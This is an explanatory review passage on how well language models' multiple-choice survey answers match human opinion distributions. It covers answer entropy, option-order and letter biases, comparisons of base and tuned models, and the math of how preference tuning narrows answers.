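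"Caricature" fairly describes the lost spread, but it also suggests consistent political views, which the data only partly support. On religion, text-davinci-003's answers were closest to those of conservatives. The researchers identified the group that best matched each model overall, then measured how often that group was also the best match on individual topics. The score for text-davinci-003 was 0.575, almost the same as davinci's 0.562.

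Telling the models whom to represent helped only a little. On 500 questions where groups often disagree, the researchers prompted the models in three ways to answer as a member of a group, and kept whichever worked best on each question. Under these generous conditions, text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 for Democrats and 0.748 for Republicans, compared with 0.817 and 0.812 for text-davinci-002 and 0.840 and 0.832 for davinci.

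### Changes to the prompt and the option order

Santurkar and colleagues repeated the analysis with the options for each question in a random order, using the same order for every model. They report that all models scored slightly lower and that the overall trends changed little. They suggest that part of the drop arose because Pew's respondents saw the options in their natural order, which may have affected their answers.

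But the size of the drop varied widely between models. For moderates, the scores of text-ada-001, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 fell by about 0.05, while those of the base models moved by 0.013 at most, and davinci's rose. The answers of the three models with the larger drops may have depended partly on the position or letter of an option. This explanation is more likely than an effect of option order on the human respondents, because the researchers compared every model with the same human answers.

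text-davinci-003's score fell by only 0.018, moving it from last place to second among OpenAI's four tuned models. This would make sense if the model usually chose the same answer even when that answer's letter changed. The narrow range of its answers would then reflect more than a preference for a particular letter, but the evidence is indirect. The check used only one shuffle per question, and its published results are similarity scores rather than entropies.

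The other check changed the instructions before the question. On the 500 contentious questions, the researchers compared a general instruction to choose one option with the dummy-question version that Wang and colleagues later reused. With the dummy question, the score for similarity to the public as a whole rose from 0.793 to 0.852 for davinci and from 0.804 to 0.853 for AI21's tuned model, but fell from 0.699 to 0.684 for text-davinci-003. All four of OpenAI's tuned models scored below the other five with both prompts. The differences among those five were smaller, and their ranking almost reversed with the dummy question, with ada dropping from first to last.

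All these checks kept the multiple-choice format. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same opinions would appear in conversation or longer written answers. They also limit their conclusions to the United States because Pew's panel covers only US residents.

### Did reinforcement learning cause it?

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their view, this training moves a model's opinions towards those of certain groups and also pushes the model towards a caricature of them. Their data are consistent with this, but text-davinci-003 was the only model in the study known to have been trained this way. With only one such model, it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from the effects of OpenAI's particular raters, training data and settings.

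The study also lacked the base model needed for a matched pair. According to OpenAI's model list, as quoted in Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, code-davinci-002 is the base model for text-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improvement on text-davinci-002. The study's base model, davinci, belongs to the older GPT-3 series. OpenAI trained the newer series on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. Some of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 may therefore come from differences in pretraining.

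The closest comparison available is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which differ in that OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for the latter. The scores for moderates fell from 0.763 to 0.705, and the scores for answering as a named group fell as well. This is the best evidence in the study for an effect of reinforcement learning, but "an improvement" could include other changes, such as new training data. There is also a precedent for caution about guessing how OpenAI trained a model. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, withdrew an earlier claim that RLHF explained unusual behaviour in text-davinci-002, after it emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. (On other kinds of prompt, it is disputed which of the two models has the narrower output.)

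AI21's models are the closest the study has to a matched pair from one developer, and they show almost no effect of tuning. The tuned j1-grande-v2-beta scored 0.804 for moderates and j1-grande scored 0.810, and both were closer to moderates than to any other ideological group. This is evidence against the idea that tuning on instructions or feedback always makes a model less representative. It provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because AI21 did not make clear how it had tuned the model. If j1-grande had already received some instruction training, the comparison would also understate the effect of tuning. Models with similar scores can also differ in entropy.

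Poor fit and low entropy also need separate explanations. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, and its score for moderates was 0.716, almost as low as text-davinci-003's 0.705. Similarity to the public can therefore drop sharply without reinforcement learning. text-davinci-003 stood out because its answers were extremely concentrated and converged on the modal views of particular groups. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused those features is stronger than the evidence that it caused the poor fit, but it still comes from a single model.

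Independent researchers can no longer settle the question by rerunning the same models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, all six of the company's models in the study were to become unavailable on 4 January 2024.

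## How much of the measured entropy comes from option order and letters

A model with a strong tendency to answer "A" will give a narrow opinion distribution on any question. If "a great deal" is the first option, the model puts nearly all the probability there, and reversing the options moves that probability to "not at all". The OpinionQA entropies come from one order per question, so they do not distinguish a strong preference for an answer from a strong preference for a letter.

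In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separated the effects of option order and letters from those of answer content by asking the same questions with the options in many orders and averaging the results. They used 25 multiple-choice questions on topics such as sex, health insurance, military service and income from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly demographic survey by the US Census Bureau. The human answer distributions came from the Bureau's public data on about 3.2 million people. The 43 models included base models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 3, and tuned ones, such as Llama 2 Chat, the text-davinci series and GPT-4.

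The letters stayed in alphabetical order while the answers moved between them. A question with two options has two orders, one with four has 24, and one with six has 720. The researchers capped the number of orders at 5,000 for questions with more options, and used at most 50 for OpenAI's models because each query cost money. They then averaged the probability of each answer across the orders, which gives the order-adjusted distribution, and did the same for each letter.

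### The preference for "A"

Over all orders, every answer appears beside the letter A equally often. A model that responds only to the content of the answers will therefore give "A" an average probability of exactly 1/k on a question with k options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define a model's A-bias on a question as the departure from that value:

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k,

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A. With four options, the A-bias is 0.75 for a model that always answers "A" and −0.25 for one that never does.

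All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in those with up to a few billion parameters, some of which almost always gave the same letter. Tuned models had about as much of it as base models, so it affects both models in a matched pair. The bias can greatly change conclusions. For example, GPT-2 seems to represent a population with too few women when the question about sex uses the Census Bureau's order, and too many when that order is reversed.

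In a follow-up with GPT-2, GPT-Neo, MPT, Pythia and LLaMA models, the researchers also shuffled the letters, so that "A" no longer always came first. The letter mattered more than the position, particularly in small models. They suspected that this was because "A" often begins an English sentence. To test this, they replaced "B" with "I", which begins sentences even more often, and the small models then favoured "I". Labelling the options with letters of similar frequency (R, S, N, L and so on) somewhat reduced letter preferences but increased position preferences. Changing the labels therefore does not make it safe to use a single order.

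### What remains after averaging

After averaging over orders, the base models had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question. The entropy of human answers varies by question. The census population splits almost evenly on sex, for example, but most people answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Before averaging, the base models' entropies had differed widely with model size. Averaging removed those differences, which suggests that they came mostly from letter and position preferences.

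Tuned models' order-adjusted entropies varied much more from question to question, though they generally stayed above those of the census population. The abstract's claim that models "across the board" trend towards uniformly random answers fits the base models well but the tuned ones only loosely.

More variation in entropy did not bring a closer match to the census. By Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over questions, every model's answers were closer to an even split than to those of the US population. GPT-4 matched the census best, but was closer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tuning clearly reduced the divergence from the census only in models with more than about 70 billion parameters.

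The choice of measure may have affected that count. Suppose 95 per cent of people answer "no" to a question and a model gives "no" a probability of 0.75. The model is closer to the people (20 points) than to an even split (25 points) by total variation distance. But it is closer to an even split (0.13 nats) than to the people (0.23 nats) by the divergence that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, which grows quickly when a model gives much probability to an answer that few people choose. Census questions often have lopsided answers like this.

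### Two entropies for one model

These high entropies can be correct even though text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on one option in OpinionQA. For example, suppose a researcher asks a yes-or-no question twice, once with "yes" as option A and once with "yes" as option B. The maximum entropy for two options is 1 bit.

| Model | Probability of "yes" as A | Probability of "yes" as B | Entropy in each order | Entropy after averaging |
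|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks "A" | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always picks "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Has no preference | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first model looks the same as the second in a study that uses one order, and the same as the third in a study that reports only the average. By the averaging identity given earlier, all of the first model's 1 bit is mutual information between the answer and the order.

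Santurkar and colleagues measured entropy with the answer options in a single order. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the answer distributions over different orders and measured the entropy of the average. If a tuned model's favoured answer changes with the order, the model could put 0.99 probability on one answer each time and still come out near an even split after averaging. Low entropy after averaging would be the stronger finding, because it requires the model to favour the same answer strongly in nearly every order.

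Another tuned model, like text-davinci-003, gives narrow answers to a single prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* had the model answer each of 20 OpinionQA questions as five described people. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer in all 50 calls. The mean entropy was 0.145 nats, or 9 per cent of the maximum.

Most real models probably combine some preference for a letter with some preference for an answer, and averaging over option orders does not fully separate the two. For example, a model's log-odds might be the sum of 1 in favour of "yes" and 3 in favour of whichever answer is labelled A. It would give "yes" a probability of 0.98 as option A and 0.12 as option B, for an average of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.99 bits. Without the letter preference, the probability would be 0.73 and the entropy 0.84 bits. A strong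 letter preference therefore pushes the average towards an even split and hides part of the preference for an answer. Small base models had the strongest A-bias, so their near-maximum adjusted entropies do not prove that the content of the answers made no difference to them.

For the census questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plot single-order entropies for the base models only, so it is also unclear how much the adjustment changed the tuned models' entropy. Their A-bias results show that option order and letters affected the tuned models' answers too, but not how much of the order-adjusted entropy came from these effects.

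### Census facts and survey opinions

The census questions ask for facts about a respondent, such as "What is this person's sex?" The prompt describes no one, so an even split is a reasonable response from a chatbot. That split is weak evidence about how the same model would answer a question on gun laws, where the raters may have preferred one view.

A model could still have relied on what it knows about the US population. The researchers tried prompts that encouraged this, including one that named the survey and one that told the model to answer as if it lived in an American household. Their conclusions did not change, but they tested these prompts only on open-weight models. For OpenAI's models, the rule for filling in missing letters may also have raised the measured entropy.

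Their method also relies on the first answer letter. Written answers varied less with option order in most of the models Wang and colleagues tested, so using them might have given lower order-adjusted entropies.

The appendices to *Questioning the Survey Responses* partly answer the objection about census facts. The researchers repeated the analysis on the Pew questions from OpinionQA and on about 2,300 questions from two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and the World Values Survey. They report results very similar to those for the census, with every tested model's answers closer to an even split than to the answers of any American demographic group or any country. They plot the entropies for these surveys without giving the numbers.

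The Pew result counts against these models usually choosing the most popular answer whatever the option order. In the earlier invented example, where the public splits 10, 40, 35 and 15 per cent over four options, a model that always chose the most popular answer would score 0.75 for similarity to the public and 0.67 for similarity to an even split. But a model that always chose the least popular answer would score 0.48 and 0.50, so the result does not rule out the models consistently choosing answers that few people share.

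Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of these extra surveys because of the cost, so they did not calculate an order-adjusted entropy for text-davinci-003 on Pew's questions.

### Apparent agreement with population groups

The same study challenges the OpinionQA findings about whose opinions the models reflect. A model whose answers are close to an even split will best match whichever group is closest to an even split. Suppose one group divides 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another divides 80 to 20. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 is 5 percentage points from the first group and 30 from the second, although it has no information about either. The match with the first group would be just as good if that group divided 45 to 55 instead.

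Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the higher the entropy of a group's answers, the better the models matched it, in a roughly linear relationship. This held in the census data, with the 50 states as groups, and in the opinion surveys, both before and after the order adjustment. It also fits several of Santurkar and colleagues' results. Their base models best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. In Pew's data, these groups' answers are closer to an even split than those of other groups in the same categories. The answers of people over 65 and widowed people, whom all the models matched poorly, are the furthest from an even split.

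Three tuned models, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, were exceptions on the Pew questions. Before adjustment, how well they matched a group was unrelated to that group's entropy. They were pretrained with the most computing power of any models in that test, so newer and larger models might be exceptions too. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes similarity scores as a proxy for group entropy in all the models and surveys it considered.

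Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that the shift of OpenAI's tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups could be an artefact of order and letter biases. The OpinionQA shuffle check gives some reason to doubt this for political ideology. The table shows similarity scores for three ideological groups, with the options in Pew's order and then shuffled.

| Model | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Liberals, shuffled | Moderates, shuffled | Conservatives, shuffled |
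|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| text-davinci-001 (SFT) | 0.715 | 0.716 | 0.707 | 0.678 | 0.670 | 0.648 |
| text-davinci-002 (SFT) | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.748 | 0.727 | 0.713 | 0.686 |
| text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | 0.721 | 0.705 | 0.683 | 0.708 | 0.687 | 0.661 |

If a group's entropy fully explained how well models match it, every model would match moderates best. The base model does, with or without shuffled options, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 match liberals best in both cases. Shuffling also widens the gap between liberal and conservative scores for all three tuned models. A preference for "A" is an unlikely cause, because random shuffling over 1,498 questions should place liberal and conservative answers beside that letter about equally often. The check used one shuffle per question, so the scores contain some chance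 variation. Even so, entropy explains the base models' results better than it explains the political views of OpenAI's tuned models.

### Order effects in newer tuned models

Later studies find that order still affects tuned models, though less in the larger ones. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine tuned models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each version of a question 25 times. All nine chose an answer more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama 3.1 8B the increase was more than 2,000 per cent, equivalent to a rise from 2 per cent of replies to over 42 per cent.

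Rupprecht and colleagues also counted how often a model gave exactly the same distribution of answers after a change to the question or its options. The two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, often did so in more than half of cases, while Llama 3.2 1B averaged under 5 per cent. An exact match over 25 repeats is likely only if a model gives one answer nearly every time, so the larger models' narrow answers seem to follow the content on many questions. But reversing the scale was among the changes that affected answers most, so exact matches were probably less common after a reversal. The study included no base models.

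Studies differ on the direction of the bias. The census study found a preference for "A", while Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for the last option. On knowledge questions with four options, *SCOPE* (2025) found that ChatGPT and Llama models most often chose the first option, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction as disputed but the size of the effect as well established. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That study used Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a tuned model, and gives the model's small size as one possible reason for the strong effect.

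Order seems to matter most when a model has no clear favourite among the options. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 base and tuned models on 12 benchmarks whose questions have right answers. They rotated the options so that each appeared once beside every letter, and counted the questions on which the model's choice changed. These changes were much rarer where accuracy was high (rank correlation −0.95) and were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a similar result for four commercial models, whose position bias was detectable only at accuracies of roughly 60 to 95 per cent. If the same is true of opinion questions, order would explain little of text-davinci-003's near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden, for example, but more of the answers to questions on which training left no strong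 preference.

Ok and colleagues also prove that, when each option appears equally often beside each letter, a letter's overall excess equals the share of questions on which the choice changes with option order, multiplied by the letter's excess within those questions. With four options, a model might change its choice on 20 per cent of questions and answer "A" every time on those, giving an excess of 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Another might change its choice on 60 per cent and answer "A" half the time on those, giving the same excess, 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. Base and tuned models can therefore have similar average A-bias even if reordering the options changes one model's answers far more often than the other's.

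Averages can also stay stable while answers to individual questions change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a tuned model on questions about social bias that offered "unknown" as an option. Moving the options changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8 per cent of questions, but the overall abstention rate from one fixed order differed from the average over three orders by only 0.21 percentage points. The small change in most models' similarity scores after the OpinionQA shuffle could therefore hide larger changes on single questions.

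Training on survey data may weaken the dependence on order. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to match human answer distributions, then tested it with shuffled options. The model's scores, 0.78 to 0.89 in the original order, fell by 0.02 to 0.08. The paper describes this drop as small compared with the gain from training and concludes that order was not a major concern in its experiments.

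## Base and tuned models compared in later studies

The OpinionQA study could not compare text-davinci-003 with the base model behind it. Later researchers studied models whose developers release both the base and tuned versions, and most of these researchers used questions from international surveys.

Many of those questions come from GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues compiled for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Of these, 2,203 come from Pew's Global Attitudes Surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They cover subjects such as democracy, immigration and whether men make better business executives than women. Each question has a separate distribution of human answers for every country where pollsters asked it.

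Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested a single Anthropic model. The company had tuned it by RLHF, with mostly North American raters, and by Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a short list of written principles. They gave the model the pollsters' questions as originally worded, recorded the probability of each option, and scored the model's similarity to each country as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

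### High confidence on some questions

Durmus and colleagues also noticed that on some questions the model was confident in one answer while people disagreed with each other. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.67 per cent of Turks and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it. If the question had only those two answers, the model's entropy would be 0.07 nats, a tenth of the maximum, compared with 0.68 for Americans and 0.45 for Russians. The mismatch with Russia is largely in which answer was favoured, because most Russians agreed on the opposite answer to the model's.

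The model's answers were less narrow when the researchers asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. It put 67.3 per cent on "depends on the situation" and 0.8 per cent on "morally unacceptable". The entropy was between 0.67 and 0.89 nats, or roughly half to two-thirds of the maximum, depending on how the remaining 31.9 per cent was divided between the other two options. Asking how someone from Russia would answer changed the favoured answer but changed the entropy only a little. The model then put 73.9 per cent on "morally unacceptable", which about 31 per cent of Russians had chosen, and by the same reasoning the entropy was between 0.60 and 0.78 nats.

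The study gives no average entropy, and without a base model for comparison it can't show that tuning narrowed the range of answers. Durmus and colleagues suggest an explanation in a footnote, citing earlier work which found that RLHF models tend to be less well calibrated than pretrained ones and to spread their probability less evenly over multiple-choice options. In another footnote, they report their surprise that varying the amount of RLHF training had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This result doesn't show whether more RLHF made the answers more concentrated.

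### A direct comparison on 861 questions

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues asked base models and their tuned versions the same questions. They used the 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions with answers from both the United States and Japan, and 120 items from the Machine Personality Inventory. Each personality item gives a statement, such as "Make friends easily", and five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

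A base model may not respond to a question with a letter unless it sees examples, so each prompt began with three answered example questions, such as how often you clean your house. The researchers ran every question five times, choosing the example answers at random each time, and averaged the five probability distributions over the answer letters.

This averaging raises the measured entropy whenever the example answers influence the model, by the identity given earlier. The example answered "C" had such an influence in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Averaging exaggerates the entropy gap between base and tuned models if base models copy the examples more, and hides part of it if they copy them less. Sorensen and colleagues do not describe shuffling the answer options, so these distributions are not adjusted for option order.

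The table gives the mean entropies, with the base model before each arrow and the tuned model after it. Alpaca and Tulu are two tuned versions of the original LLaMA.

| Base and tuned model | Tuning | GlobalOpinionQA | Personality items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.96 to 0.99 | 1.23 |
| LLaMA, Alpaca | SFT | 1.38 → 1.15 | 1.40 → 1.02 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | SFT | 1.38 → 0.67 | 1.40 → 0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | RLHF | 1.20 → 0.61 | 1.04 → 0.65 |
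| Llama 2 13B, Chat | RLHF | 1.19 → 0.51 | 1.22 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 7B, IT | SFT and RLHF | 1.40 → 0.81 | 1.47 → 0.41 |
| davinci-002, gpt-3.5-turbo | unknown | 1.24 → 0.76 | 0.82 → 0.90 |

The paper does not state the unit of entropy. Rows can still be compared with each other, but the unit is needed to tell how close a model is to an even split. On the five-option personality items, the maximum is 1.61 nats or 2.32 bits, so the 1.47 for Gemma's base model is close to the maximum if the unit is nats and well short of it if the unit is bits.

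### What the entropies show

On GlobalOpinionQA, the entropy of the base models' answers exceeds the human figures by 0.20 to 0.44, while that of every tuned model except Alpaca is 0.15 to 0.48 below them. Tuning therefore moved most of these models from too much spread to too little. The two models closest to the human figures are both tuned, with Alpaca slightly above and Gemma 7B IT slightly below. A base model is a good reference point for measuring the effect of tuning, but its entropy is not a good estimate of how much people disagree.

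The personality items show a less regular pattern. Two of the five base models are above the human figure, Llama 2 13B almost equals it, and the other two are below it. All the tuned models are below it.

Sorensen and colleagues write in their appendix that all the base models had higher average entropy than their tuned versions, but their table contains an exception. In the GPT-3 family, entropy on the personality items rose from 0.82 to 0.90. This is weak evidence against the general pattern because they could not confirm that davinci-002 is the base model of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they advise caution with that family's results. The same doubt applies to the family's fall from 1.24 to 0.76 on GlobalOpinionQA.

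The appendix also states that base models have, on average, "100% more entropy" than tuned ones. Across the twelve comparisons in the table, the base models average 1.26 and the tuned models 0.75, which is 68 per cent more for the base models. Averaging the twelve percentage differences instead gives 82 per cent. The published figure fits the Llama 2 and Gemma pairs, the ones known to involve RLHF. In those pairs, the base models average 1.25 and the tuned models 0.62, a difference of 102 per cent. Individual comparisons range from 9 per cent less entropy in the base model, for the GPT-3 family on personality items, to 259 per cent more, for Gemma on the same items.

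Alpaca and Tulu account for part of this variation. The paper's captions label both as RLHF models, but its model list gives their training as instruction fine-tuning, which is SFT. Although they share a base model, entropy on GlobalOpinionQA fell by 17 per cent in one and 51 per cent in the other. Lower entropy after tuning is therefore not in itself evidence of preference tuning.

Base models were also closer to the human answers in nearly every comparison, though a check with shuffled answer labels indicated that entropy explained only part of that advantage.

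### Newer model families

Three later studies compare base and tuned versions of other models. They report distances from a target distribution, which give only indirect evidence of how spread out the answers are.

*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compares a new training method with the base and tuned versions of three model families. For each survey question, it describes the setting to the model, rescales the probabilities of the valid answers and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance) from the human distribution. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) compares Llama 2 7B with its chat version on survey questions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee test matched pairs of base and tuned models on artificial tasks, such as simulating a fair coin, where the prompt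 states the correct distribution. They request 200 answers per task, one at a time.

The calibration error is the average difference between the probabilities a model assigned to answers and how often those answers were right. A higher number in the table means a worse match.

| Model family | Questions | Read-out and measure | Base | Tuned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | GlobalOpinionQA | answer probabilities, Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.094 | 0.270 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
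| Qwen3 14B | GlobalOpinionQA | same | 0.088 | 0.274 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GlobalOpinionQA | same | 0.108 | 0.163 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
| Gemma 3 12B | World Values Survey, individual answers | answer probabilities, calibration error | 0.015 | 0.223 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
| Qwen3 14B | World Values Survey, individual answers | same | 0.020 | 0.191 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | World Values Survey, individual answers | same | 0.012 | 0.024 | *Spectrum Tuning* |
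| Llama 2 7B | survey questions | prompt without examples, distance from human answers | 0.173 | 0.308 | *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | five stated distributions | 200 sampled answers, total variation | 0.20 | 0.45 | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 7B | five stated distributions | same | 0.20 | 0.54 | Jang and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | five stated distributions | same | 0.19 | 0.34 | Jang and colleagues |
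| Llama 3.1 8B | the 70/30 split alone | same | 0.15 | 0.02 | Jang and colleagues |

*Spectrum Tuning* attributes the tuned models' worse match largely to "low-entropy, spiky distributions". The divergences measure fit rather than spread, so they do not prove this explanation.

The World Values Survey rows come closer to measuring concentration. The model saw some of one respondent's answers and had to predict another. Gemma 3's tuned version predicted 40.4 per cent of answers correctly, almost as many as the base model's 42.1 per cent. But its average penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the respondent's real answer, was 4.10, compared with 1.50 for the base model. Splitting the probability evenly over ten options would give a penalty of only 2.30. At that accuracy, the tuned model's average penalty could be so high only if it gave the real answer very little probability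 when it was wrong. Qwen3's penalty also rose, from 1.74 to 4.35, with almost no change in accuracy.

Overconfidence in a wrong option is the most likely cause, although probability assigned to text that is not a valid answer would also increase the penalty. An unfamiliar prompt format is less likely to be the cause, because *Spectrum Tuning* tried three formats on each tuned model in this test and reported the best result for each model.

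Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no effect on the same test. Its penalty rose from 1.57 to 1.76, and its calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.024, which is still small. Its match to the human answers on GlobalOpinionQA also worsened much less than in the other two families. The three models are similar in size, so differences in how the developers tuned them are a more likely explanation than scale.

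Jang and colleagues tested models against exactly known target distributions, so we can sometimes infer the spread of a model's answers from their distance to the target. Qwen2.5's tuned version was 0.80 from an even split over five numbers, the largest distance possible, which means it gave the same number every time. Its distance from a fair coin was 0.50, also the maximum. On the other three tasks, its distances exactly matched those of a model that always gives the most likely answer. The base models did better but were not reliable, and all three failed on both of the uneven five-way distributions.

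The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Llama 3.1's tuned version reproduced a 70/30 split almost perfectly and did better than its base model, although it did much worse on the fair coin. These results show that tuning can remove variation even when the prompt asks for it. But following an instruction to randomise is a different task from answering an opinion question, and the results do not measure the entropy of the same models' opinions.

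### Differences in how base and tuned models answer

Base models' wider answer distributions sometimes cover only part of what the models would write. *Spectrum Tuning* tested models on survey questions without example answers, and the base models put only about half of their probability on valid options.

Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, tested Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models on descriptions of invented people, such as a job applicant or a worker with a given wage. They sampled 200 written answers to each description and asked for only a number on a scale. The base models gave invalid answers far more often than the tuned ones. They often wrote text in another format, and sometimes listed several options without choosing one. Researchers must discard such replies, so a comparison of the remaining answers covers nearly all of a tuned model's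 output but only a selection of the base model's.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models, reading token probabilities from the base models and asking the tuned ones to write out percentages. This is reasonable for finding each model's best prediction of human answers, but because the methods differ, the results don't allow a direct comparison of spread between base and tuned models.

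### Tuned models tested alone

Some recent studies did not test a base model. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3.8 27B on psychological questionnaires. On the six items of the Maximization Scale, the models' answers had a mean entropy of 1.24 bits when they were not given a description of a person to simulate, compared with 2.20 bits for people and a possible maximum of 2.32.

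About 60 per cent of those answers were at the midpoint of the five-point scale, and the rest were at its two ends. Answers at the ends of a scale add a great deal to variance, so the variance was comparable to that in the study's other conditions and would not have revealed the loss of entropy on its own. Two of the three models ran at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which lowers entropy slightly, but the paper reports that the answers bunched together regardless of temperature.

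*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures spread differently, by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. For a model, this is the sum of the squared shares of the answer options. In the gun example from the beginning, it is 0.33 for the public and 0.94 for the invented tuned model. The prompts described a demographic group, and the paper compared the models' answers with those of people in that group. Before any training on survey data, three of the four models tested gave matching answers more often than people did on every survey, with the largest gap on the World Values Survey. The fourth was close to the human level.

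The paper calls these starting models "base models", but it seems to use the term for any model before the study's own fine-tuning. The prompt also tells the model to select a single option, as one would instruct a tuned model. If the starting models had only next-token training, the result would contradict the comparisons above. It is best read as evidence that concentration varies between models.

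*SocioBench* (2025) provides a clearer contrary case in Qwen3 32B, which tended to spread its answers more evenly than real respondents did. The study compared four tuned models with people on ten questions about family and health, where people's answers already clustered on a few options. The models' answers generally clustered more than people's, and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct's clustered the most. Ten questions are too few to characterise a model. Qwen3 32B also has no published base model, as Weeber and colleagues note, so outside researchers can't tell whether its answers were spread even more widely before tuning.

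The variety of simulated answers also depends on the subject of the question. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, simulated answers to partisan questions varied almost as much as real ones, while answers about personal judgements varied far less than real ones. An average of this variation over a whole survey therefore depends partly on the survey's mix of topics. The language models predicted individuals less accurately than the conventional prediction models did, but the variety of their answers was more realistic.

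The lack of a base model is usually the main obstacle to making this comparison for the largest commercial models. Jang and colleagues extended their artificial tasks to five more families of tuned models, some at the scale of leading commercial systems. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, each family gave one number most often (73, 47, 53, 42 or 1). The researchers could not obtain matching base models at that scale, so their own before-and-after comparisons extend only to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

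## Which stages of training lower the entropy

Comparing a base model with its released version shows the combined effect of all the training in between, usually SFT followed by preference tuning and, in recent models, a further round of reinforcement learning. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the narrow answers of text-davinci-003 to RLHF, and there is a mathematical argument that preference tuning should have this effect. But experiments on intermediate models show that SFT can also narrow answers.

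### Why preference tuning can sharpen an answer

RLHF and DPO aim at the same optimum. Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The reference model, with probabilities π_ref(y), is the model as it was before preference tuning, usually after SFT. Training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)],

which is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. To find the best distribution, define

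π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π*(y)].

The term β ln Z does not depend on π. The remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum.

The rewards come from comparisons between replies. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of annotators who prefer answer A to answer B is exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]. If 60 per cent prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Putting this into the formula for π* gives a simple rule for the odds of A against B:

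final odds = reference odds × (annotators' odds)^(1/β).

The table applies the rule to a question with two answers. The last three columns give the tuned model's probability of A.

| Annotators preferring A | Reference model's probability of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 51% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
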